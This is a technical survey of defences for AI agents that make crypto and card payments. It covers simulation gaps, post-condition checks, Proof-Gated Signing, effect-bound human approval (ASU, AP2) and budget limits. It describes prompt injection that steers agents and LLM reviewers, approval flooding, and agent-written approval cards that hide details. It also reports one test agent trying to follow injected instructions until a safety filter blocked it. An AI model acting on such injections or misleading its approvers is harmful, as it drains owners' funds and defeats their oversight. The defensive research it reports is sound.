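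A contract can sometimes detect that it is running in a simulation. MetaMask and the wallet Rabby set the network fee price to zero in their simulations, so a hostile contract could pay the user when the price was zero and take the user's money otherwise. *WalletProbe* found 26 deployed contracts whose payments or calls to other contracts depended on such values. After the researchers reported the problem, both wallets stopped showing simulation results for transactions that depend on these values.

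In some systems, a second language model checks whether a proposed payment fits the user's task, which a spending cap cannot do, and returns "allow" or "deny". This reviewer usually runs on the agent operator's server, before signing. Sistla and colleagues object that such a reviewer is probabilistic and itself open to prompt injection, so it can't support a formal guarantee. The threat model should therefore assume that an attacker may steer the reviewer as well as the agent.

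### Change after the check

A simulation predicts what a transaction would do if it ran at the moment of the check, but the transaction executes later, when conditions on the chain may have changed. An attacker can exploit this delay in several ways.

The sandwich attack is the best-known example. Many blockchain token exchanges use a pool, a contract that holds two tokens and sets the price from the amounts of each. Buying one token raises its price. An attacker who sees the agent's pending purchase buys first, lets the agent buy at the higher price, then sells at a profit. The gate's simulation was accurate when it ran, but the attacker's purchase changed the pool afterward.

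Contracts can also change. Many are upgradeable, so an administrator can replace the code behind an address, and an allowlist that contains the address will still allow the payment. If a token charges a transfer fee, its owner can raise the fee while a payment is pending. The blog post *T₀ vs T₁* cites a January 2025 case that the anti-fraud group Scam Sniffer documented. A user's wallet showed a small incoming payment of ETH, but the attackers changed the contract during the half minute the user spent reading, and the transaction took about $460,000.

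All ten products in *WalletProbe* that offered simulations were vulnerable to changes from an earlier transaction in the same block. The study calls this an inherent limitation because a simulator can't predict which transactions will come first. *EIP-draft*, a forum proposal for Ethereum, describes the underlying problem as users signing call data rather than outcomes. A plain payment in an ordinary token is less exposed because the signature fixes the recipient and the amount. The risk is greatest when someone else's contract determines how much the wallet pays or receives.

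Even when the check happens on the chain, a permission can change between the check and the payment. ERC-4337, a widely used standard for smart-contract wallets, collects operations from several users into a bundle and validates them all before executing any. Replies to *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* describe a case in which the first operation in a bundle freezes an agent's permission and the second spends under that permission. The second has already passed validation, so it still executes unless the wallet checks the permission again when it pays.

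### Post-conditions

A post-condition addresses this by checking the result. The wallet records its balances, makes the payment, reads the balances again and cancels everything if the result is outside set bounds. These steps form one transaction, which the chain executes completely or not at all, so nobody can change anything between the payment and the check. An attacker can still alter prices, fees or code before the transaction executes, but the wallet cancels the payment if the result is bad enough.

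Traders already use a simple version called the minimum output, which cancels an exchange that returns too little. In an agent wallet, the agent usually sets this minimum, and a misled agent can set it to zero. The minimum also covers only one token in one exchange, so it would miss a second, hidden transfer in the same transaction. MetaMask's balance-change rules let the owner set the bounds, but someone has to choose a sensible number for each token.

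*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes building post-conditions into Ethereum itself. A wallet could attach read-only checks that run at the end of a transaction and inspect every change it made to balances, stored data and code. If a check failed, the network would cancel the changes but still charge the fee, because otherwise attackers could make it do unlimited work for free. The proposal is still a draft, so current wallets have to put post-conditions in their own contracts.

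### How Proof-Gated Signing works

The gate in Ghosh's Proof-Gated Signing works out each transaction's post-conditions itself and proves that they enforce the owner's policy. Ghosh calls changes after this check "state drift". As in the threat model described earlier, the attacker can steer the agent and act on the chain after the check. The attacker can also read the post-conditions in the pending transaction. The guarantee depends on the same five trusted components: the gate and its key, the wallet contract, the token contracts, the price source and the policy.

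The policy has four structural rules and a value rule. The structural rules are:

- Money sent to accounts controlled by a private key may go only to allowlisted recipients, up to a cap for each.
- No untrusted address may keep an allowance after the transaction.
- Contracts that the wallet owns must keep their owner.
- Tokens without a known price may not enter or leave the wallet.

The value rule is the one introduced earlier, which limits the unexplained loss *L* to a share of the outgoing value *V* plus a small fixed sum:

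*L* ≤ *sV* + *f*,

with *s* set to 3% and *f* to $25, so a $10,000 exchange may lose at most $325 at the reference prices.

Suppose the agent proposes to exchange 10,000 USDC for WETH, a token worth the same as ETH, when the reference price of WETH is $2,500. A perfect exchange would return 4 WETH, and the pool offers 3.98. The gate proceeds as follows:

1. It simulates the transaction and records the effects: 10,000 USDC leaves and 3.98 WETH arrives. It also records allowances, payments to recipients and changes of ownership.
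2. It refuses the proposal if the simulation fails or the effects break a structural rule.
3. It asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, whether any prices within 0.5% of the reference would break the value rule. The worst case is USDC at $1.005 and WETH at $2,487.50. The loss is then $149.75 and the limit is $326.50, so the proposal passes.
4. It sets the post-conditions. The wallet may lose no more than 10,000 USDC and must gain at least 99% of the simulated WETH, or 3.9402.
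5. It asks the solver whether any result within these bounds could break the value rule. The worst-case loss is now $248.75, still under the limit. If this test had failed, the gate would have required the full 3.98 WETH, and it would have refused the proposal if that had failed too.
6. It signs the transaction together with the post-conditions. The wallet contract executes both, and cancels the transaction if any condition fails.

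Checking the worst permitted result is enough, because if it satisfies the rule, any better result does too. Each extra dollar left in the wallet reduces the loss by a dollar but lowers the permitted loss by at most three cents. If a sandwich attack cuts the return to 3.90 WETH, the wallet cancels the exchange. At the reference prices, this exchange can lose at most $149.50, below the general limit of $325.

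The 1% tolerance in step 4 lets an exchange go through after a small price movement, but an attacker who reads the post-conditions can try to take that 1%. Ghosh therefore treats the tolerance as a security setting as well as a convenience. Setting it to zero would leave the attacker nothing to take, but the smallest unfavourable price movement would then cancel the exchange.

Ghosh concedes that a programmer could check the extreme cases of this policy by hand, without the solver. The solver becomes more useful when the rules link several tokens or the prices move together. It also returns a set of prices that would break the rule, which the agent or the owner can use to correct the proposal.

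### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the gate on a simulated blockchain, with a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The 260 scenarios were ten variants each of 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of harmless task. A scenario counted as harmful if, with no defence, more than $1 reached accounts that the attacker controlled or that destroy funds, or if ownership of a contract holding the owner's reserves passed to someone else. Measuring harm this way meant that no gate's success was judged by its own rules.

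| Defence | Attacks prevented | Harmless cases passed | Value lost to attackers or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation with the same policy | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without receipt checks | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The simulation in this comparison was stronger than an ordinary wallet preview because it applied the structural rules and the value rule, and lacked only the post-conditions. It still missed all 50 scenarios in which something changed after the check. The allowlist missed 40 of them and stopped the other ten, which used an upgradeable pool, only because that pool wasn't on the list.

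Under Proof-Gated Signing, the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50 scenarios. The wallet cancelled the transaction in 40 of them. In the other ten, an attacker who had read the post-conditions looked for a profitable sandwich attack within them and found none, although the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario from an unprotected wallet. The result in those ten depends on the test's settings, because the pool's 0.3% fee on each of the attacker's trades used up most of what the 1% tolerance allowed. In a larger pool or one with a lower fee, an informed attacker might take part of the tolerance, which the guarantee permits.

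The allowlist's overall score also depends on the choice of scenarios. It prevented all 90 attacks that didn't involve a change after the check, because those attacks used addresses, contracts or functions that weren't on the list. An attacker who found a way to profit through a listed pool would do better. The allowlist also refused all ten harmless exchanges on an honest pool that wasn't listed, while Proof-Gated Signing allowed them.

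The nine attacks that succeeded against Proof-Gated Signing were slow drains. Each transaction stayed within the value rule, and only a limit on the session's total loss stopped the attacker. Proof-Gated Signing also refused three harmless exchanges of $100,000 to $117,000 that cost between 2.2% and 2.6%. These costs are below 3%, but the rule has to hold when both prices are at the unfavourable end of their range, which lowers the highest acceptable cost to about 2% for exchanges of this size. An owner could allow these exchanges by raising *s*, but every other exchange could then lose more too.

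A typical check took 0.16 seconds. At an ETH price of $2,500, it added $0.10 to $3.08 to the network fee, depending on how busy the network was.

### What the audit changed

After the independent audit exposed the flaw in how the gate credited payments, Ghosh added an attack that exploited it through a token's transfer fee. The token's owner set the fee to zero before the check and raised it to between 30% and 90% before the payment executed. The wallet sent exactly the simulated amount, so its balance looked correct, but the recipient received only 10% to 70% of that amount. Proof-Gated Signing stopped all ten variants because it also tests what the recipient receives, while a version without that test let all ten through.

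The auditors also found that the draft included no attack that adapted to the post-conditions. They found too that it attributed every simulation failure to changes after the check, although slow drains had caused some of them. Ghosh corrected both problems. The draft's guarantee had looked sound until someone asked whose balance the gate was measuring, which is a good reason to have outsiders challenge a formal claim.

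Ghosh designed both the gate and the tests, so the 93.6% figure applies to these attacks and doesn't predict performance against real attackers. The test environment was also simple, with fixed reference prices and basic pools, and Ghosh didn't measure how often conditions change between check and execution on a real chain. The proof is stronger evidence for the guarantee because it covers every change on the chain, as long as the trusted components work correctly. The tests are more useful for showing that the program works as described and where its rules are too restrictive. A rerun with the same code reproduced all 1,300 results, which confirms only that the program behaves consistently.

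### The language-model reviewer and live agents

Ghosh also tested a reviewer based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 120 of the scenarios. One version saw the task and the decoded transaction, and a second also saw the simulated effects. Both versions stopped 58.3% of the attacks, but they missed different ones. Proof-Gated Signing stopped 93.3% on the same scenarios.

| Attack (five variants each) | Stopped by reviewer | Stopped by reviewer with simulation | Stopped by Proof-Gated Signing |
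|---|---|---|---|
| Payment straight to the attacker | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Fake exchange pool | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich attack | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Pool's code replaced after the check | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Fake bridge to another blockchain | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The simulation helped with the fake pool, which underpaid immediately, so the loss was visible. But when the attacker replaced a pool's code after the check, the reviewer approved all five attacks with the simulation and only two without it. The simulation showed a normal exchange because the attacker hadn't yet changed the code, and the reviewer apparently took this as evidence of safety. Three changed verdicts from one model are weak evidence of the effect's size, but the cause is easy to understand and could mislead a human reviewer too. A reviewer that sees a simulation should also see which contracts an administrator can still change.

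The reviewer did flag all five sandwich attacks before anything had gone wrong, because the agent had set the minimum output to zero on a large exchange. Proof-Gated Signing doesn't check for this. The reviewer also refused all five harmless exchanges with the same setting, which is reasonable caution but would annoy an owner. Ghosh regards the two methods as complementary, with the reviewer refusing risky proposals and the gate guaranteeing a limit on whatever goes through.

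In a further 20 trials, two live agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku, operated the wallet. Each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained an injection. Both ignored a forged invoice and an advertisement for a fake pool. Both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (a service that claims to move funds to another blockchain) they had found in documentation, and the gate refused it. Haiku also reported trying to follow two other injections, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked those calls before they reached the gate. The agents knew they were in a test environment, which may have made them more careful. The trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the attacks likely to reach a capable agent's gate are those in which the fake service looks exactly like a real one.

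### Losses outside the guarantee

The guarantee applies only to transactions that execute through the gate. The most important gap is signed messages that aren't transactions, such as permits. An owner or agent can sign a permit for free to grant an allowance, and whoever holds it can later submit it to the token contract without going through the gate. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) argues that a wallet should check what a signed message lets others do, because the displayed details aren't enough to determine this. The message has to limit the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution to stay within the owner's instructions.

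An owner can close part of this gap by not letting the agent sign messages. Alchemy's sessions list message signing and transaction sending as separate capabilities, so an agent that only sends payments doesn't need permission to sign messages. If an agent does need that permission, its messages require a separate check, with limits as strict as those on transactions.

Proof-Gated Signing also can't price everything a wallet may hold, such as collectibles and some investment positions. It blocks movements of unpriced tokens, which is safe but rules out legitimate trades in obscure ones. It checks only allowances that appear in the simulation or that the agent granted earlier in the session, so an allowance granted before the session could remain open. If a token contract reports false balances or an intruder obtains the signing key, a trusted component has failed and the proof no longer applies.

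A bridge takes money on one blockchain and pays it out on another. The gate detects only the loss, so it blocks real and fake bridges alike. The owner has to add real bridges to a list, and protection from fake ones then depends on the accuracy of that list. An attacker can also disrupt the agent without profiting, by changing conditions so that the wallet repeatedly cancels transactions. The owner pays the network fee each time, and the agent doesn't finish its task.

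Fixed rules can't check whether the owner owes a payment. Sistla and colleagues concede that if an attack stays within the specified limits, no formal rule can stop it without blocking useful work. A second invoice for work already paid for is one example. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, runs eight fixed checks on each action, including limits, allowlists and a check for first payments to a new recipient. It sends any action that fails a check to the owner's device for approval. The duplicate invoice could pass all eight, so an owner who wants to catch it would have to review payments that the rules allow.

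## Relying on a person to approve payments

The case for human approval is that only the owner knows which payments they wanted. The owner may catch a duplicate invoice that passes every rule, because they remember paying the bill in March. They may also know that the contractor agreed to a discount by phone, which neither the agent nor the gate has a record of.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out how banks and other payment providers must confirm that a customer consents to an online payment. The provider must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code that the customer then generates works only for that amount and payee. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. A provider may accept each code only once, must block further attempts after at most five failures in a row, and must protect what the customer sees from tampering.

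The regulation lets a provider skip the approval check for online payments of up to €30, within a limit on their total or number since the last check. The provider may also skip it for payments to recipients on a list the customer has set up, but adding a recipient to that list requires the full check. An agent wallet could similarly require approval only for new recipients and large amounts. Owners who hold their own crypto keys have no payment provider to apply such rules, so their wallet software has to apply them.

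### Two conditions for a useful approval

Even if the approver is honest and nobody has tampered with their device, an approval can fail if the agent controls the question, the answer or what happens afterwards. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) requires that an attacker who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and that the approval commits to exactly the action that executes.

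The first condition, which comes from two-factor login, is that the agent must not be able to supply the approval itself. If it can, the approval offers no protection against whoever controls the agent. Two-factor login fails in a similar way when a user types both the password and the one-time code into the same phishing page, because the attacker then has both factors.

Effect binding, which ties an approval to the exact payment, meets the second condition. Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that does this. For the contractor's $2,000 invoice it would work as follows:

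1. The agent sends the proposed payment to a gateway, which is a gate on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.
2. The gateway writes the payment in a standard form and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
3. The gateway stores the payment and shows it to the owner on a card on their phone. The agent receives only a reference number.
4. If the owner approves, a passkey (a private key kept on the phone) signs the digest together with the reference number and a random value.
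5. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored payment. If the agent has changed the recipient or amount, the digests don't match and nothing happens.

Marking the approval as used stops the agent from collecting $4,000 by using the same $2,000 approval twice. The card in step 3 is a trusted display because the gateway produces it from the stored payment, using code the agent can't influence. ASU also limits repeated requests so an attacker can't keep asking until the owner gives in.

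Effect binding fixes the instruction. For a plain transfer, this also fixes the result, but in a token swap the price can still change after approval. The approval should therefore also cover the post-condition, and the card should show the minimum amount the wallet can receive. Showing only the simulated amount is not enough, because that amount isn't guaranteed.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, to prove that ASU executes only payments the owner has approved. The proof rests on three assumptions: the owner bases the decision on the trusted part of the card, nobody else can register the first passkey in the owner's name, and the page on the phone shows the payment that the passkey is about to sign. When the researchers removed any one of them, Tamarin found an attack. The third is needed because a passkey doesn't display what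 it signs, so the owner depends on the page.

This guarantee covers the owner's consent but doesn't limit how much they can lose. If an attacker sends a convincing fake invoice and the owner approves a card that accurately describes the payment, the owner loses the money even though every component worked as designed.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest form of approval is a "yes" in the agent's own chat. The agent writes the question there and can also read and write where the answer arrives. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the owner. A chat confirmation can help prevent an honest misunderstanding, but it fails the first condition.

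A better design sends a card to the owner's phone, so the agent can't approve the payment itself. If the agent still writes the card's text, the card may describe the usual payment to the contractor while the stored payment goes to somebody else. The gateway will execute the stored payment with a valid signature, even though the owner agreed to a different one. Effect binding can't fix this, because the mismatch exists before anyone signs.

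ASU produces the card from the payment itself. It lists every recipient in the title, makes hidden characters visible, and flags anyone the owner hasn't paid before. It puts the agent's explanation in a separate, initially collapsed box marked as untrusted. In one test, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the request when shown the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all refused it when shown the card.

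Even an accurate approval card gives the wallet's owner little to judge if it shows only a blockchain address, a long string that few people can recognise. The wallet can add a name from the owner's own address book, but a name taken from the invoice would put the attacker's text back on the trusted display.

Current software often falls short of these conditions. Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten frameworks for building agents pause for approval. In four of the eight cases where they could measure binding, someone with access to the paused task, its stored history or a later processing step could change what executed after the approval. They could test seven frameworks for a limit on the number of requests within a run, and none had one. These results describe the default functions, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

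The researchers also tested the approval form in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Payments of 10 and 10,000 produced identical requests, and both executed after the approver accepted. MCP's specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode. Microsoft's published approval design did much better because it ties each approval to the whole action and accepts it only once, but it leaves limits on repeated requests to the developer.

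### Signed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies effect binding to purchases from merchants. Google created AP2 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an open-standards industry association. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to write specifications for purchases that agents start.

A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and a Payment Mandate, which proves to the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. When the user is present, a purchase runs like this:

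1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout with its contents.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, and each includes a digest of the merchant's signed checkout.
3. A "Trusted Surface" shows the contents to the user and obtains their consent and the signatures. AP2 forbids the use of a language model in this part.
4. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential.
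5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor completes the payment.

Because both mandates contain the same digest, nobody can use the approval for a different cart. These are "closed" mandates, for one specific purchase.

If the user will be away, they instead sign "open" mandates, which name the agent's public key and set constraints such as a budget or a list of permitted merchants. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the merchant and credential provider check that the purchase meets the constraints. This suits someone who wants concert tickets the moment they go on sale, but it loses the advantage of asking the user, who has approved only the rules and can't object to a payment they haven't seen.

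AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. It lists these threats and measures:

| Threat | Measure |
|---|---|
| Someone uses a stolen Payment Mandate for another checkout | The mandate refers to its own checkout |
| Someone combines an open mandate with the wrong closed one | The closed mandate contains a digest of the open one, and only the named agent's key can sign it |
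| An agent changes a payment or requests one without approval | The credential provider and payment processor verify the user's signature, and checks on the constraints cover amount and payee |
| Someone steals a payment credential | The provider releases it only after verifying a final mandate, for that transaction |
| An injection makes the agent choose a bad product | The constraints limit the damage |
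| The agent spends one open mandate several times | The agent must wait for a rejection before signing again, and other parties may refuse overlapping mandates |

The first four measures use signatures and digests that other parties can check. The fifth assumes that the agent may buy the wrong thing. The last is weaker than it looks, because the page makes the model-driven part of the shopping agent responsible for waiting, though it otherwise treats that part as a potential attacker. The credential provider, card network and payment processor may refuse but are not required to. An owner who relies on an open mandate's budget should find out which of these companies keeps the running total.

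Kodathala and colleagues ran into the same problem. AP2's constraint checks rejected every binding attack they tried, but accepted two payments that each fitted a budget if the developer hadn't stored and added up earlier spending. They also found that AP2's sample approval card shows a name chosen by the merchant, while the mandate binds the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look the same to the user. This flaw is in the sample code and doesn't affect the signed mandate.

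*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the protocol more broadly and lists 48 threats, eight of which it rates as high in at least one type of deployment. Its main objection is that a signature protects a mandate only after it is signed. Before then, an attacker can manipulate the product listings, tool results and messages between agents that shape the mandate, and so obtain a valid signature on a purchase the user didn't intend. The researchers found no complete public deployment, so they demonstrated all eight high-rated threats on their own test system. Their results show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they would be.

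Aviv and colleagues also distinguish the claim that the Trusted Surface contains no language model from the claim that it displays payments accurately. AP2 can require that the surface contain no language model, but ordinary code can also shorten a name or hide a fee. Accurate display is therefore a separate requirement, and someone has to check it in each product.

According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorised the agent to do. Card companies may eventually use records of that authorisation when they decide whether to accept a payment or settle a dispute.

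### Tests with simulated approvers and language models

To measure what a trusted display adds, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Each pair combined a user's task with a harmful one. The agent requested the harmful action and described it as what the user wanted. A program simulating the approver then compared the card with the user's task. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases when the agent wrote the card and in 3% with ASU's card. In that 3%, the policy allowed the action without asking for approval, as it did for fetching a web page. In the banking tasks, the rate fell from 67% to zero.

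This approver never overlooked anything on the card, so the 3% is a best case. With a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever the screen included one, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with either card, because ASU's card still contained the explanation. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. A wallet maker who can't be sure that owners will ignore the agent's text has a good reason to leave it out.

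Effect binding made an even clearer difference after approval. Attacks that changed the action or reused the approval succeeded in every trial when the approval covered a whole task or session, and failed in every trial when it named the exact action and worked only once. This protection didn't require an attentive approver, because the gateway compares the digests.

The researchers then gave the approver's job to 15 current language models from nine companies. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The models caught 30% of the attacks when judging from the agent's descriptions, and no model caught more than 52%. They caught 98% with the trusted card, and the weakest model caught 90%. The hardest attacks to catch on the card replaced a detail with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

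The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw the agent's descriptions. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages, and the models objected to it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. Wallet payments may have a similar problem, because a raw payment can contain codes and technical fields that look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know their purpose.

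These results apply directly to a wallet that uses a language model to approve payments, although an attacker may also try to manipulate that model.

Using a separate phone made no measurable difference in the experiments. The researchers compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a second device or a signature. The two gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and in all the AgentDojo tests. The three differences came from an option to "allow similar" requests, which only ASU offered. But the experiments never let the attacker control the computer's display, so they couldn't have detected the main benefit of a separate phone. The phone also produces a signature that an outsider can verify later if there is a dispute.

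### Approval fatigue

An approver who gets many requests may stop examining each one carefully. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They describe users who, faced with frequent prompts, approve everything blindly or switch to a "YOLO mode" in which the agent no longer asks. The prompts often give users little reason to read them. For example, a request to run an ordinary build command doesn't reveal that the build will also read the user's private keys.

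Attackers can deliberately tire the approver by flooding them with requests. Against a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked differences, flooding succeeded in every trial without limits and in 45% to 60% of trials with ASU's limits. The standard settings allow one open request per session and six calls a minute, and block the agent after three refusals. This isn't enough because an approver who misses one bad request in five has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of approving at least one of three. A lower refusal limit gives the attacker fewer chances, but it also blocks an honest agent after fewer misunderstandings.

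Asking a person to approve fewer payments helps only if the dangerous ones still require approval. Kodathala and colleagues modelled an approver who becomes more likely to say yes with each request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway requested approval for every action and in 62% when it never did. The rate was 31% when it requested approval only for amounts and new payees, and most of those successful attacks used actions that no longer required approval. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed strength of the fatigue, so an owner can't use these figures to determine which policy is best.

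Some products offer to stop asking for approval once the user has approved the same kind of action several times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more. If so, twenty quick approvals in a row are a poor reason to raise an agent's spending limit. The study also suggests showing users whether they can undo an action. A wallet could do this by marking which payments are final.

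A standing permission also makes the first decision more important. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, ASU's "allow similar" option helped an approver who read most of the card, because the permission fixed the recipient and the gateway blocked any change to it. The success rate of attacks on this option fell from 20% to zero for that approver, but rose from 30% to 70% for a careless one, because one approval also covered later requests.

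### How people decide

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. No attacker was involved, but seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The people who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones. About a third of them approved an unrequested $12 insurance policy or $25 airport lounge pass.

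Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, including spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They saw fewer requests than the first group, about 11 compared with 18, yet approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that came up, so the number of prompts can't fully explain careless approval. People in every group reported a high sense of control, so an owner's confidence in an approval system is weak evidence of how well it protects them.

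Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. Almost everyone allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of the help. Yan also added people to the group with standing rules after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable. The small purchases are still worrying because an attacker can get a payment approved if it looks useful and costs little, even when the owner sees exactly what it is.

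*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps people refuse harmful requests. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four displays to review 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Two thirds of the unsafe requests looked harmless in isolation. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only the invoice totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, and only the agent's earlier steps showed that the file contained the full invoices.

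| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instruction and log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display described the effect in a sentence and linked it to the supporting events. For example, it showed that the attachment came from the raw invoices and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instruction.

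Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The fourth display organised the same information as the log, but the gain from this was uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30. Hossain and colleagues also made sure that every statement in the study was correct. In their tests, the software meant to produce such statements detected 89.2% of violations, so people relying on it would get no warning of the rest.

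When attacks are rare, an owner with these error rates would refuse far more good payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose an owner reviews 1,000 payments a year, of which ten are fraudulent. At the study's rates, an owner with the ordinary prompt would approve between five and six of the ten and refuse about 80 good payments. With the fullest display, they would approve two or three fraudulent payments, refuse about 140 good ones, and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. The fullest display is worth the extra time and refusals if each fraud costs $5,000, but not if it costs $5. An owner who sees one bad request in a hundred would probably read less carefully than the study's volunteers, who saw one in two, so the number of missed frauds could be higher.

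### Why the results cannot be pooled

The simulated approver let 3% of attacks through with a trusted card, and the volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with the fullest display. An average of the two would not describe any real approver, because the tests used different attacks and screens. The 3% also includes actions that executed without anyone being asked, while the 24.2% covers only requests that a person saw and approved.

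The simulated approvers also behave as the researchers programmed them to. One overlooks a change in the first part of an email address 20% of the time because Kodathala and colleagues chose that number. Their scripted tests ran 27,108 trials, while Hossain and colleagues collected 960 decisions. If someone pooled the results by trial, scripted trials would outnumber human decisions by 28 to one, and the margin of error would be narrow because the same assumptions had been run many times. More trials with the same program can't reveal how often a tired owner overlooks a changed address. The language models made their own decisions, but they don't get tired or bored and may miss different things from people.

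Simulations are useful for testing whether the display contains enough information to detect an attack. If a program that compares every visible detail can't detect it, a person won't either. A person might detect an attack that the program detects, but only studies with people can estimate how often, and neither of the two human studies involved owners protecting their own money.

The owner can rely fully on effect binding and single use as long as the gateway and the device work, because neither control depends on anyone's attention. The approver's judgement reduces the expected number of losses, but any guarantee should be based on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get a bad payment approved. The maximum loss from that mistake is the largest payment the owner can approve, which is the entire balance if the wallet lets them approve any amount from their phone.

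## Relying on limits to the possible loss

An owner who keeps $2,000 in the agent's wallet can't lose $50,000 from it, even if a tired approver accepts a convincing fake invoice. People who rely on loss limits expect some attack to get past the agent, the rules and the approver, so they decide in advance how much an attacker can take. Alqithami describes compromise as "a matter of when, not if". A limit works even when nothing detects the attack, as long as the amounts are counted correctly.

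*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) applies this thinking to crypto exchanges. In October 2026 the exchange Binance reported unauthorised withdrawals of about $6.3 billion, and its preliminary investigation found no evidence that its private keys had leaked. The paper's proposed protocol is designed to block payments that no customer requested, with a separate spending limit in case that fails.

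### Low balances and budgets

The simplest limit is a separate wallet with little money in it. The blockchain enforces it by rejecting any transfer larger than the balance, so the limit holds even if the gate fails or an intruder copies the agent's key. Circle, which issues USDC, advises people who run trading agents to commit only funds they are comfortable spending.

A low balance offers little protection if the wallet refills automatically. If a script adds $200 whenever the wallet is empty, and an attacker empties it every hour, the owner loses $4,800 a day. Whatever authorises refills is therefore a trusted component, and Syed and colleagues require refills to be authorised independently of the system that makes payments.

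For a budget, which caps spending over a session, a day or a longer period, the trusted component is the program that keeps the running total, either in the wallet contract or on a provider's server. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for access to web services, states the guarantee formally. If *cᵢ* is the cost of an accepted payment and *B* is the budget for the period, then

Σ *cᵢ* ≤ *B*,

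as long as the program checks each payment before it settles and no cost is negative. This holds for any sequence of requests, including one that an attacker chooses.

Simultaneous payments can exceed a budget if the program checks several of them before adding any to the total, because each one appears to fit. Syed and colleagues' test program checks the total and reserves the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt. They sent it 64 simultaneous requests of 20 units each against a budget of 100, and it accepted exactly five in each of 20 runs. Without the reservation, all 64 could have passed, for a total of 1,280 units. The program ran on one computer, so the test doesn't cover a budget shared between servers that may lose contact with each other.

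*Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which AI agents overran a budget, suggests a way to prevent such overruns when an agent delegates work. The programmer represents the budget as an object that code can split but not copy. An agent that gives part of its budget to a helper no longer has that part, and the programming language rejects code that tries to spend the same budget twice.

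In another test, Syed and colleagues gave the attacker the key that certifies customers' instructions, so every false payment looked genuine. The attacker submitted 100 payments of nine units, each with another unit reserved for fees. The attacker got 90 units when the budget was 100 and 450 when it was 500. The budget limited the loss because it applied whether or not the instructions were genuine.

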